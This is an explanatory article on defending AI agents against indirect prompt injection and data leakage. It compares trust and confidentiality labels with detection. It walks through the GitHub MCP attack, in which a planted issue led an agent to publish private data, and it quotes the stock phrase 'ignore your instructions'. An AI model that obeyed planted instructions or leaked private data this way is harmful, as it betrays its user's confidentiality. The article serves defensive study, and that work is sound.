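# Trust and confidentiality labels for AI agents, compared with filtering and detection, as defences against prompt injection and data leakage

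## How agents are hijacked and how they leak data

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing which tools to call and when, and reading their results. The tools let it search a mailbox, open a web page, edit a file or send a message. This exposes the agent's user to two security problems. The first is indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read during a task, such as an email or a web page. The agent may then follow them as if its user had given them. The second is data leakage, where the agent passes information to someone who has no right to read it. This can happen because an attacker steered the agent or because the model made a mistake.

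Engineers use two main kinds of defence. In one, software labels every piece of data by who could have written it and who may read it, and ordinary code blocks any tool call that breaks a rule about those labels. In the other, a program tries to recognise malicious text and block or clean it.

### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. A user makes a request, such as asking the agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The software around the model sends the model this request, the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request that the software run a named function with arguments the model has picked. For a tool call, the software runs the function, appends the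 result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

The model only outputs requests to run tools, and the application has to execute them. Ordinary code in the application can therefore block any request before the tool runs.

The conversation also records whether each message came from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. But the software turns the whole conversation into a single string before each query, and the markers of origin become part of that string. Training can teach a model to give these markers weight, but nothing forces it to. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in text and cannot reliably rank those instructions by source once everything is in one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Ariel Fogel of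 the firm Pillar Security made the same point at a conference covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. In an indirect injection, the attack comes through an outside source and the user is the victim. In the taxonomy of *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a source is untrusted if the system's policy designates it so, and an attacker who corrupts a trusted source may get past restrictions that apply only to untrusted ones.

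### An issue in a public repository

The running example comes from Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). Programmers use GitHub to keep code in public or private repositories, and anyone can file an "issue", usually a bug report, on a public one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and files and propose changes in the repositories that its user can reach.

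Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company, set up an account with several private repositories and a public one holding a Pacman game. They then filed an issue on the public repository. According to Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they complained in the issue that the project's author deserved more recognition, and asked the reader to read the descriptive files in all of the author's repositories and add a chapter. Playing the user, the researchers asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the public repository's open issues.

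The agent read the issues until it reached the planted one. It then fetched material from the private repositories and wrote it into a pull request (a proposed change) on the Pacman repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request named private projects and revealed the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

No tool malfunctioned here, and the agent had permission for every step. Invariant Labs therefore called the weakness architectural and argued that GitHub could not fix it by patching the server. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching. GitHub (2025) later began scanning agents' tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks one common form of theft, but a scanner that looks for credentials is not designed to catch other private data, such as a salary.

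A company that sells security tools ran this demonstration on its researchers' own data, with one model from the spring of 2025. It shows that the route exists but does not measure how often it succeeds. The route is ordinary, however. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 92.3% of the MCP tools examined did not sanitise outside data before it reached the model, and many of the working attacks needed only fixed text in a place an attacker could write to.

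### Injections found on the open web

Criminals may not use the attacks that researchers can build. In April 2026 Google published a search of the public web for planted instructions. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages, for stock phrases such as "ignore your instructions". They used Google's Gemini model to judge the intent of each hit and whether it looked out of place on its page, then reviewed the results by hand.

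Most of the injections Google found were mild. Site owners had hidden text telling AI assistants to change their tone, to recommend the owner's business or to stay away. One page lured agents to a second page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were written to steal data or delete files, and Google thought these looked like pranks or experiments by individuals. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, so the rise could be from a very low base.

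Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. The report catalogues 22 techniques for building and hiding injections, found on pages that tried to trigger payments, extract sensitive information or destroy data. One page advertised "military glasses" and carried hidden text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked against an ad checker in use. It grades severity by what attackers wanted because it has little information about which attacks succeeded.

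There is good evidence that attempts are happening and increasing, but very little evidence about their results. Both searches looked at web pages. An attacker who wants a particular company's data would more likely send a message to an inbox that the company's agent reads, and neither search covered inboxes.

### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can leak data even when nobody has attacked it. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a user named Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet authorised to see them. An agent that has read both emails may include Priya's numbers in its reply to Marco.

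Costa and colleagues write that models misread what users want and issue needless tool calls even when every source is trustworthy, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack. A defence that searches for malicious instructions will find none in Priya's email or in Marco's, but a rule about who may read the sales figures applies whatever led the agent to send them.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

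A user can check for Willison's "lethal trifecta" before connecting any tools to an agent. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. That communication can be as inconspicuous as loading an image from an address the attacker supplied, because the request can carry stolen text. A link that the user clicks can carry it too. The GitHub server provided all three conditions by itself. *ASTELD* (2026), drawing on a security analysis by Microsoft, finds the same conditions in OpenClaw, an agent with full privileges on its user's device. It adds that an attacker could have the agent write the malicious instructions into its memory files, where they remain after a restart.

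Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the specific channel through which data could leak. Users who combine tools from several suppliers don't get such fixes, because no single vendor controls the combination.

Meta made the idea into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

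- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs human approval or another reliable check on its actions. This rule is broader than the trifecta because "changing state" covers deleting files and spending money as well as sending data out.

Meta gives the example of an imaginary Email-Bot that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can restrict the bot to mail from trusted senders, so that the instructions never reach the model, or run it in a test environment with no sensitive data to steal. Alternatively, the developer can let the bot read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Each restriction makes the bot less useful. For example, a bot limited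 to trusted senders cannot read mail from strangers.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent with only two of the three properties is safe. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the pairing of untrusted input with the power to change state as "safe", since such an agent can do harm without touching private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any sensitive system counts as well as access to private data, so such an agent should be able to act only where nothing important is at stake, as in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Fogel went further, saying that research already shows attacks working with only two of the properties present, but this claim is hard to assess because Infosecurity Magazine's report names no study.

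How well Meta's rule works depends largely on what counts as "sensitive". An ad reviewer of the kind that Unit 42's scam page targeted can approve a fraud without any private data, because it only has to read the page and record a verdict. If the approval system itself counts as sensitive, as it does on Ayzenberg's reading, the reviewer has all three properties and the rule holds. But a great many useful agents then have all three, because they act on systems that somebody cares about. Meta also accepts that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads only mail from trusted colleagues has two of the properties, and it can still send Marco's sales figures to the wrong colleague.

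### Two families of defence, and how to measure them

The Rule of Two constrains a whole session, while information-flow control, the label-based family of defences, applies to individual pieces of data within it. Software gives each piece an integrity label (who could have written it) and a confidentiality label (who may read it), copies the labels to anything derived from it, and checks them against a policy before a tool call runs. In Microsoft's retelling of the GitHub case, the issue is labelled untrusted and the private repository's content private, and the policy bars an agent that has read both from posting in public. The code doesn't have to determine whether the issue was malicious.

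Defences based on detection have to recognise an attack to stop it. A detector classifies text or behaviour as malicious or harmless, and a sanitiser removes suspected instructions before the agent reads them. If neither finds anything, the agent runs without added restrictions, which makes the approach attractive but also dangerous when an attack has been missed.

A third defence is to train the model to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI did this for the agent in its Atlas browser, according to a post by its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, that Willison quotes. Stuckey also called prompt injection an unsolved problem in that post. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise does not expect anyone to solve it once and for all. Costa and colleagues class both training and filters as probabilistic, because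 they make a hijack less likely without ruling it out. Developers can combine training with either of the other two defences.

Tests of all these defences report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or attack scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two rates can differ greatly if the attacker can keep trying within a scenario. For example, if each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 87% for a hundred attempts.

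Detectors also have a false positive rate, the share of harmless items that they flag. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms, because most of what an agent reads is harmless. If ten of 10,000 documents carry an injection, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% will block about a hundred harmless documents along with whichever of the ten it catches. Google's researchers met this problem when they searched the web for injections and naive matching returned mostly research papers and articles about prompt injection. Unit 42's article opens by telling AI agents not to follow the attacks it quotes, which is a harmless instruction in the form of an injection.

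Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. The other measures can be misleading without it, because code that refused every tool call would reduce the rate of successful hijacks to zero but leave the agent able only to reply with text.

Costa and colleagues measured security and utility on the AgentDojo benchmark. The version they used has 97 user tasks set in a simulated office workspace, chat service, travel agency and bank, each with working tools and invented data. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's instructions in data that a tool will return during the task. Code then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The benchmark's stock attacks are fixed templates, so a low attack success rate shows resistance only to those templates, and an attacker who has studied the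 defence may do much better.

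## What the labels say and how they combine

The labels that software now attaches to emails and web pages come from military computing in the 1970s. The US Air Force wanted a single computer to serve people with different security clearances, so it funded research on how to keep secrets from users not cleared to see them, even when some programs misbehaved.

### Secrecy, integrity and the lattice

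Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, described such a machine mathematically. Each file has a classification, each running program has a clearance, and both have need-to-know categories such as project numbers. A compromise happens when a program gains access to information without the right clearance or need to know. A program cleared for secrets could still leak them by copying a secret file into an unclassified one, so the later Bell-LaPadula model restricts both reading and writing. A program may read only data at or below its own level and write only to places at or above that level. Information therefore cannot move to a lower level, whatever the program does.

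MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) deals with sabotage. One of its examples is a database of transport routes that many programs may read and that military logistics would depend on in an emergency. A secrecy level cannot protect this database, because reading it is harmless but altering it could be disastrous. MITRE therefore gave programs and data a separate integrity level and reversed the secrecy rules. A program may read only data of its own integrity level or higher, and may write only to data of its own level or lower. Computer scientists call this the Biba model, after the report's author, Kenneth Biba. An agent that reads a stranger's GitHub issue and then edits a company's code moves information from a lower integrity level to a higher one, which the model forbids.

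*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) shows that any scheme of this kind must have a set of labels, a relation that defines where data with each label may flow, and an operation that computes the label of a result from the labels of its inputs. Denning derived the properties of these parts from the meaning of "flow". For example, if a program may copy *a* into *b* and *b* into *c*, a rule against copying *a* into *c* achieves nothing, so the relation must allow that flow too. As a result, a sequence of operations is secure whenever each operation in it is secure, and code can check an agent's tool calls one at a time.

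A result must also have a label at least as restrictive as the label of each input. Otherwise, a program that may not store *a* in a file but may store *a* + *b* there could set *b* to zero and store *a* anyway. But the label should be no more restrictive than necessary. If *a* and *b* may each flow into *c*, then a value computed from both may flow there too. The label that meets both conditions is called the least upper bound, or join, of the input labels. A finite ordered set with a lowest element and a join for every pair of elements is a lattice.

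### Readers and writers

Costa and colleagues apply this mathematics to agents. They write x ⊑ y if data labelled x may flow to a place labelled y, and x ⊔ y for the join. They reverse MITRE's ordering of integrity and put untrusted data at the top, so that a higher label means more restriction for both secrecy and integrity. The simplest labels take one of two values, and more detailed ones are sets of people.

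| Label | What it records | x ⊑ y if | x ⊔ y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality, two values | public or secret | x is public or y is secret | secret if either is secret |
| Integrity, two values | trusted or untrusted | x is trusted or y is untrusted | untrusted if either is untrusted |
| Confidentiality, reader set | who may read the data | every reader in y is also in x | x ∩ y |
| Integrity, writer set | who could have written the data | every writer in x is also in y | x ∪ y |

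Reader sets combine by intersection. A summary of two documents reveals something about both, so only people who may read both should see it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read the other, only B and C may read the summary.

Writer sets combine by union, because anyone who could have changed either document could have influenced the summary. If the same two groups are the possible writers, A, B, C and D could all have influenced it. As an agent combines more sources, the set of permitted readers can only shrink and the set of possible writers can only grow.

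The order in the table follows from the join, since x ⊑ y holds exactly when x ⊔ y = y. For reader sets this means x ∩ y = y, so data may move to a place with the same readers or a subset of them. Public data has everyone in its reader set, so it can go anywhere.

Denning used sets differently, to list the kinds of sensitive information in a file, such as medical, financial and criminal records. A file that draws on medical and financial records gets both tags, so the join is a union even though these labels protect secrecy. As with reader sets, combining data narrows who can read it, because each extra tag excludes the people who lack permission for that kind of record.

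A full label has one part for integrity and one for confidentiality, and software computes the join of each part separately. In the GitHub attack, the planted issue is (untrusted, public) and the private repository's content is (trusted, private). Neither label is above the other in the order, because the issue is less trusted and the repository's content is more confidential. Their join is (untrusted, private), the most restrictive of the four possible labels. Neither source has that label on its own, and an agent that had read only one of them would be less dangerous. The two parts of the label cover two of the three conditions in Willison's trifecta. The third, the ability to send data out, depends on the tool the agent tries to call next.

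### The reply to Marco

In the example of Alex's inbox, Microsoft labels each email with the people who can already read it. Priya's email with the sales figures has the label {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's email has the label {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, the label of anything it writes is

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent may show Alex a draft, but it may not send the draft to Marco on its own.

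Now suppose that Priya had copied Marco into her email. The calculation becomes

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco},

and the agent may send the reply. The text of the two emails and the text of the reply could be identical in both cases. Only the list of recipients has changed, and a program can read that list without understanding a word of the emails.

The same calculation blocks some harmless messages. In the original case, the label {Alex} also excludes Priya, because she was not a recipient of Marco's email. If the agent has read both emails, it must ask Alex before thanking Priya for her own figures or telling Marco "I'll get back to you", because the label covers everything the agent writes at that point, whether or not it includes a sales figure.

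The order in which the agent reads and answers emails also matters. If it answers Marco's email before opening Priya's, the reply has the label {Alex, Marco} and can be sent. Starting a fresh conversation for every email would avoid most of these blocks, but the agent could then no longer use information from one email to answer another, which is often the reason for giving it the whole inbox.

Writer sets show a different risk in the same inbox. Besides Alex, the possible writers of a reply based on both emails are {Priya, Marco}, which is fine if Alex's company trusts its staff. But if the agent also opens a message from an unknown sender, that sender joins the set, and from then on a rule that requires trusted writers will block the agent's actions.

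### Why one email affects the whole conversation

In an ordinary program, a statement such as *c* := *a* + *b* shows which inputs produced the result. A language model's output doesn't show this, because every token in the model's context can affect every token it produces. If an agent reads twenty emails and then writes a sentence, nobody can prove which emails shaped it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats keeping information from different sources separate inside a model as an open research problem.

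Costa and colleagues therefore assume the worst, and treat every output as if it depended on everything in the context. Their method works as follows:

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions start out as trusted and public, unless the developer chooses other labels.
2. When a tool returns a result, the software joins the label of the result with the label of the conversation so far.
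3. When the model requests a tool call, the call and its arguments take the label of the conversation.
4. Code checks the call against the policy. If the call runs, the result takes the join of the call's label, the labels of its arguments and the labels of all data that the tool may have read. Any data that the tool may have changed takes this label as well.

The starting label in step 1 is convenient but can be wrong. If Alex types a confidential figure into the request, the figure counts as public by default.

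The last part of step 4 matters when an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory files. If the software stores labels with files, a note the agent wrote after reading a stranger's email stays untrusted, and an agent that opens the note a week later becomes untrusted too. If the software drops the labels, the attacker's text looks like the agent's own notes when an agent reads it later.

Denning had already distinguished places whose label is fixed from places whose label changes with their contents. An agent uses both. The conversation's label changes with each new message, so the software only has to update it. Marco's inbox and a public repository have fixed labels, so the software has to compare the conversation's label with the destination's and refuse the transfer if they don't fit. A link displayed to the user can also be a destination. Microsoft suggests treating it as a public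 channel unless its host is on an approved list, which covers attacks that hide stolen text in an image address.

The drawback of assuming the worst has been known since the 1970s. The "low-water mark" policy, one of several in MITRE's report, lowers a program's integrity level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read and never raises it again. The report describes the policy's behavior as "rather disagreeable". A program could read one untrustworthy file and lose the right to change the files it needed for its work, and the only remedy was to restart it.

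Agents have inherited the problem, which researchers call label creep. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that once an untrusted issue enters the conversation, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the issue. Some researchers are working on finer methods, such as finding the messages that influenced a response and regenerating the response from those messages alone.

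MITRE's strict integrity policy avoids the creep by forbidding the program to read the bad file. A program that tries is refused but keeps its privileges. But under this policy an inbox assistant trusted to send mail could not open a message from a stranger, so it would be of little use to most people. Letting the label change allows the agent to read the message and report to the user, even if it can do less afterwards.

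### Where labels come from

Joins only combine existing labels, so somebody has to write code that assigns the first ones. Costa and colleagues have each tool label the data it returns, because the tool's code can identify the mailbox, website or database it has just read. Each part of a result can have its own label, so a list of ten emails can have ten reader sets.

In a sample from Microsoft, the code that labels GitHub issues is only a few lines long. A wrapper around the tool fetches the issue, marks it as untrusted because the repository's owner does not control who writes issues, and marks it as public or private to match the repository.

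Software can take reader sets from access lists, such as the list of people with access to a shared document or the list of members of a group chat. These lists usually exist already, and companies have a reason to keep them correct even if they don't use agents.

Writer sets are harder to get right. The sender of an email can type any name into the "From" line, so software should record Priya as the writer only if the mail system has authenticated the message as hers. Even an authenticated message may include text Priya didn't write, such as a customer's complaint she forwarded. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with web browsers. A browser usually loads each script from an explicit address over an encrypted connection, so it can identify the script's source. It is much harder to establish the origin of an instruction that reaches an agent.

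Developers can also reasonably disagree about a label. Microsoft's sample wrapper marks all issues as untrusted, including those in private repositories. GitHub's own MCP server, which Microsoft helped to extend, marks issues from private repositories as trusted. Trusting these issues makes sense if only colleagues can file them, but a colleague may well paste in a stranger's bug report. Marking them as untrusted covers this case, but it also restricts an agent that only works with text from colleagues.

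Microsoft proposes to infer labels for unlabelled tools from the annotations that MCP tools can carry. These describe, for example, whether a tool only reads data and whether it deals with the outside world. The software would assume that everything in a tool's arguments may reappear in its result. It would mark results from tools that reach the outside world as untrusted, and results from tools that require a login as private. This will often restrict the agent more than necessary, but the errors are on the safe side as long as the annotations are correct.

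Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has the opposite default. According to Microsoft, it treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer adds a tool that fetches web pages and forgets to label it, an attacker's page enters the conversation labelled as trusted and public, and the code that checks labels does not block it. Microsoft lists this among the framework's limitations and has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. They probably should, because a developer will notice when an overly strict label blocks a call, but an overly lax label causes no visible problem until somebody exploits it.

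*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) enforces labels through a programming language. The agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, which checks the type of every value before a program runs. In one example, the agent compiles a bibliography and may only use records from DBLP, a database of publications. The function that fetches a record from DBLP returns a value of type "Trusted", and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only this type. The agent's code has no other way to create a trusted value. If the model invents a reference and tries to save it, the program fails the type check and never runs. "Trusted" means only that the record came from DBLP, so a mistake in the database would pass the check.

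All of these methods depend on correct labels at the start. MITRE's report already noted that its integrity policy protects data only to the extent that somebody has assigned the levels properly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels, and the code that carries and checks them, as part of the "trusted computing base", the set of components that must work correctly for any guarantee to hold. The model is outside this set, so a developer who adopts labels no longer has to trust the model's judgement, but does have to trust every wrapper, including those that other companies wrote.

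### Labels in software in 2026

Developers can already try labels in several products from Microsoft and GitHub, but the labels are off by default.

Labels have to pass between the agent and its tools, which often run on another company's server. Microsoft puts them in a metadata field that MCP provides in tool calls and results. Software that supports labels reads the field, and other software can ignore it. A label can apply to a whole call or to a single argument, because an argument may differ from the call in how trusted it is or who may read it. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent posts a message to a Teams channel. The call is labelled (untrusted, public) because the agent decided to post after reading something untrusted, while the text of the message is labelled trusted and has a reader set of two people.

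This use of the metadata field is Microsoft's own convention. The company plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal to add labels to the protocol. Until other suppliers adopt the same format, most MCP servers will return results without labels.

GitHub's MCP server returns labels if the user adds a setting to its configuration. Files and issues from public repositories are labelled public and untrusted, and those from private repositories are labelled private and trusted. The server labels only the result as a whole. If a result mixed items from public and private repositories, the only safe label would be the join, (untrusted, private), even if the agent needed just one public item.

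For servers that don't produce labels, Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that sits between the agent and the server and adds them. It supports selected tools for mail and Teams. To add another server, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy for the tool. A company with a handful of tools could manage this, but an agent connected to dozens of servers would need a lot of such code, and somebody would have to update it whenever a tool changed.

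GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for labels behind a feature flag. With the flag on, Copilot keeps a label for the conversation, updates it after each tool result and attaches it to each tool call. It enforces policies for selected tools of the GitHub MCP server. According to Microsoft, the feature does not yet cover all tools or support other MCP servers, so a user who also connects Copilot to a mailbox can't rely on the flag to protect the mail.

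Agent Framework is the option for developers who build their own agents. Microsoft announced label support for it in May 2026, as an experimental part of the core Python package from version 1.3.0. Microsoft advises developers to stay with ordinary tool calls if all of an agent's data comes from one trusted source and goes to one trusted destination, or if the worst the agent can do is give a wrong answer.

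Some of these labels are too coarse for Alex's inbox. Agent Framework has three confidentiality levels: public, private, and a highest level for data such as personal details. Priya's email, Marco's email and the reply would all be private. A rule that keeps private data out of outgoing mail would stop the reply to Marco, but also every other reply based on private mail. Without that rule, the labels would let Marco have the sales figures.

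GitHub's labels have the same weakness when a programmer works for two clients. Both clients' repositories are private, and the join of two private labels is private, so the label doesn't stop the agent from copying one client's code into the other's repository. Reader sets would prevent this. Microsoft's gateway can handle them, but only for tools whose access lists a developer has connected to the labels.

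## Rules on tool calls and what they guarantee

Labels have no effect until some code acts on them. GitHub's labelling package for the Go programming language only defines the labels (pkg.go.dev, 2026). According to its documentation, a separate service enforces them. Any such service needs a rule for each tool it controls.

### Trusted action and permitted flow

Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls them "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Suppose an agent requests a tool call with label ℓ, and the call's arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ.

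Trusted action applies to consequential calls, such as paying a bill or deleting a file. The call runs only if

ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (trusted, _),

where the underscore stands for any confidentiality label. The rule therefore requires that no untrusted data influenced either the decision to call the tool or any of the arguments.

Permitted flow applies to calls that send data somewhere. If the data has the reader set S, and R is the set of people who will be able to see it at its destination, the call runs only if

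S ⊑ R, which for reader sets means R ⊆ S.

In words, every recipient must already be one of the data's permitted readers.

The decision to call a tool needs its own label because untrusted text can influence a call without appearing in it (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*). For example, a tool's name may come from the developer's list even though a stranger's message led the agent to choose it. An agent repairing software may learn from an error log which file failed, but nothing in the log should count as approval for a change.

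A developer can apply either rule alone, require both, or let a call run if it satisfies at least one. These options differ when an agent sends a message:

| Situation | Trusted action alone | Permitted flow alone | At least one | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted context, recipients may not read the data | blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Untrusted context, recipients may read the data | blocks | allows | allows | blocks |
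| Trusted context, recipients may not read the data | allows | blocks | allows | blocks |
| Trusted context, recipients may read the data | allows | allows | allows | allows |

Under permitted flow alone, an attacker can still hijack the agent and make it send an insult or an advertisement, as long as the recipients are allowed to read everything in it. The rule only limits the damage, by stopping the agent from sending private data to anyone outside the reader set. Trusted action alone prevents the attacker from causing the call, but an agent that has read only trusted text can still send a secret to the wrong person. Requiring both rules prevents both problems, but an agent that has read a stranger's email then needs the user's approval to answer it.

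In their tests, Costa and colleagues required at least one of the two rules for sending email and posting messages, and both for adding participants to a calendar event. For payments, deletions and password changes, they used a weaker form of trusted action that checks the decision's label but not the arguments' labels. This form would let an agent pay a bill into an account number taken from an untrusted document if the decision to pay came from trusted text. The full rule would block the payment. Kolluri and colleagues let the developer choose which arguments need to be trusted, and a payment's destination is an obvious candidate.

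### Robust declassification

Declassification means letting confidential data reach new readers. It is robust if untrusted data cannot influence the decision to release the confidential data. Requiring every call to satisfy at least one of the two rules makes declassification robust, because a call that breaks the permitted flow rule can then run only in a trusted context.

Microsoft has published a policy of this kind for a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel. The code goes through these steps before each post:

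1. If the agent requested the call in a trusted context, allow it.
2. Otherwise, fetch the list of channel members. If all of them may read the message, allow the call.
3. If some of them may not, ask the user, and identify the people who would gain access.

The policy also has a "deny" outcome, but only as a fallback for when the software cannot compute the number of members without permission. Whenever it can, the condition for asking the user is met, because that condition only requires the number to be zero or more.

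In the call from the previous section, an agent that has read something untrusted wants to post a message announcing a new model's launch date to a channel. Only two people may read the message. If they are the channel's only members, the agent can post it without asking. If the channel has a third member, the user sees a question naming that person. But if the agent had read only trusted text, it could post the message to all three without asking.

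Costa and colleagues justify this last outcome by assuming that a release from a trusted context is intentional. That is doubtful, because they also warn that models misread what users want even when all the data is trusted. In Alex's inbox, the emails from Priya and Marco could well count as trusted, since both are colleagues. A mail policy built like the Teams policy would then let the agent send Priya's sales figures to Marco. This would not happen in Microsoft's account of the inbox, where permitted flow applies whether or not the context is trusted. Robust declassification defends against attackers, so a company that also worries about its agent's mistakes should check the readers every time.

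### The GitHub attack, label by label

In the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, the user asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. With GitHub's labels, the run would go as follows:

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user makes the request | (trusted, public) | (trusted, public) |
| The agent reads the public issues | (untrusted, public) | (untrusted, public) |
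| The agent reads the private repositories | (trusted, private) | (untrusted, private) |
| The agent requests a pull request on the public repository | (untrusted, private) | the check blocks the call |

The agent can read the private repositories even after it has read the planted issue, because Kolluri and colleagues' rules always permit calls that have no consequences, and here reading only brings data to the agent. The attacker has now hijacked the agent, because the model has followed the planted instructions, and the private data is in its context.

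The pull request then fails both rules. It fails trusted action because the conversation is untrusted, and it fails permitted flow because anyone can read a pull request on a public repository, whereas only a few people may read the private files. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, the software reports a refusal like this to the model, which can then carry on with the rest of the user's task. The agent could still summarise the issues for the user, since Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as harmless.

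Now suppose the user asks the agent to answer a bug report about the Pacman game, and the agent reads only the public issue and the public code. The conversation has the label (untrusted, public) when the agent tries to post a comment on the issue. The call again fails the trusted action rule, but it passes the permitted flow rule because everything the agent has read is public. Under a policy that requires at least one of the rules, the agent posts the comment without asking the user. If the policy required both, an agent could never answer a public issue on its own.

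An agent that works only on private repositories can also finish its task, because GitHub labels their content as trusted. Microsoft's policy for this case blocks public posts only when the context is both untrusted and private. An agent that has read only private code can therefore publish some of it. This is convenient when the user asked for it, but the policy doesn't prevent a leak if the model misunderstood the request.

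Letting the agent comment freely in public also means that someone could plant an issue that makes it post an advertisement under the user's name. The labels would be the same as for an honest reply, so a developer who wants to prevent this has to treat public comments as consequential and require a trusted context for them.

### Non-interference and explicit secrecy

Computer scientists have a strict definition of keeping a secret, called non-interference. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of all the data that an agent's tools can reach, and write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if they agree on everything public. They may differ in their secrets. An agent satisfies non-interference if, for every such pair,

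d₁ =ₗ d₂ implies d₁′ =ₗ d₂′,

where d₁′ and d₂′ are the states after the agent has run. Anyone who sees only public data then learns nothing about the secrets, because the public outcome would have been the same with different ones. The definition also works for integrity if "untrusted" takes the place of "secret". In that case, changing the attacker's text must not change anything labelled trusted.

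Costa and colleagues aim for a weaker property, explicit secrecy. Take any run that starts from d₁, finished or not, and let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

for every d₂ with d₁ =ₗ d₂, g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

Checking explicit secrecy amounts to replaying the same tool calls on data with different secrets. If one of the calls copies a private file into a public folder, the replay puts different text into that folder, so the run violates explicit secrecy. But the replay uses the calls the agent made the first time, so it cannot show whether different secrets would have led the agent to make different calls.

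Read literally, the formula also misses leaks through the text of an argument, because that text is a fixed part of g. If the model reads a secret and types it into a pull request, the replay publishes the same words whatever the private files contain, so the formula shows no difference. The label check does block this pull request, because the text inherits the conversation's label. In this respect, the check is stricter than the property Costa and colleagues use to describe it.

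An implicit flow is information that people can infer from an agent's choice of actions. Suppose Alex tells an agent to post a standard out-of-office note to the team if Alex's private calendar shows a hospital appointment. The note is a stored text that the whole team may read, and the software inserts it without the model retyping it, so the note keeps its own label. The post satisfies permitted flow, which depends on the note's label and not on the confidentiality of the decision to send it. But a colleague who knows about the arrangement can tell from the note that Alex has an appointment, and from its absence that Alex doesn't.

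Non-interference would rule this out. Costa and colleagues rejected it because, in practice, it would bar an agent from using any tool that may write public data after using one that may read secrets. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, also enforce only explicit secrecy. They also leave out side channels, such as the time a call takes or the length of a network packet.

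Another response is to check for implicit flows one at a time. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a system that replaces a suspect source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still make the same call. In one example, an agent forwards an email only because another message told it to. The call disappears when that message is replaced, which is a sign of implicit control. The test needs an extra model query for each call it examines. Its confidence score is the model's own estimate, so the test is closer to a detector than a guarantee.

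### The branch not taken

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* how an implicit flow can get past software that tracks labels. In their example, a program tells a model to remember that *x* is false. If a secret value is true, the program then tells the model to set *x* to true. Finally, it asks the model for *x*.

If the secret is true, the additional message makes the conversation secret, so the answer is secret too. If the secret is false, the program skips that message, so the conversation stays public. The answer "false" is then public too, and it reveals the secret. Software that labels only the data that moves cannot catch this leak, because the information comes from a message that the program never sent.

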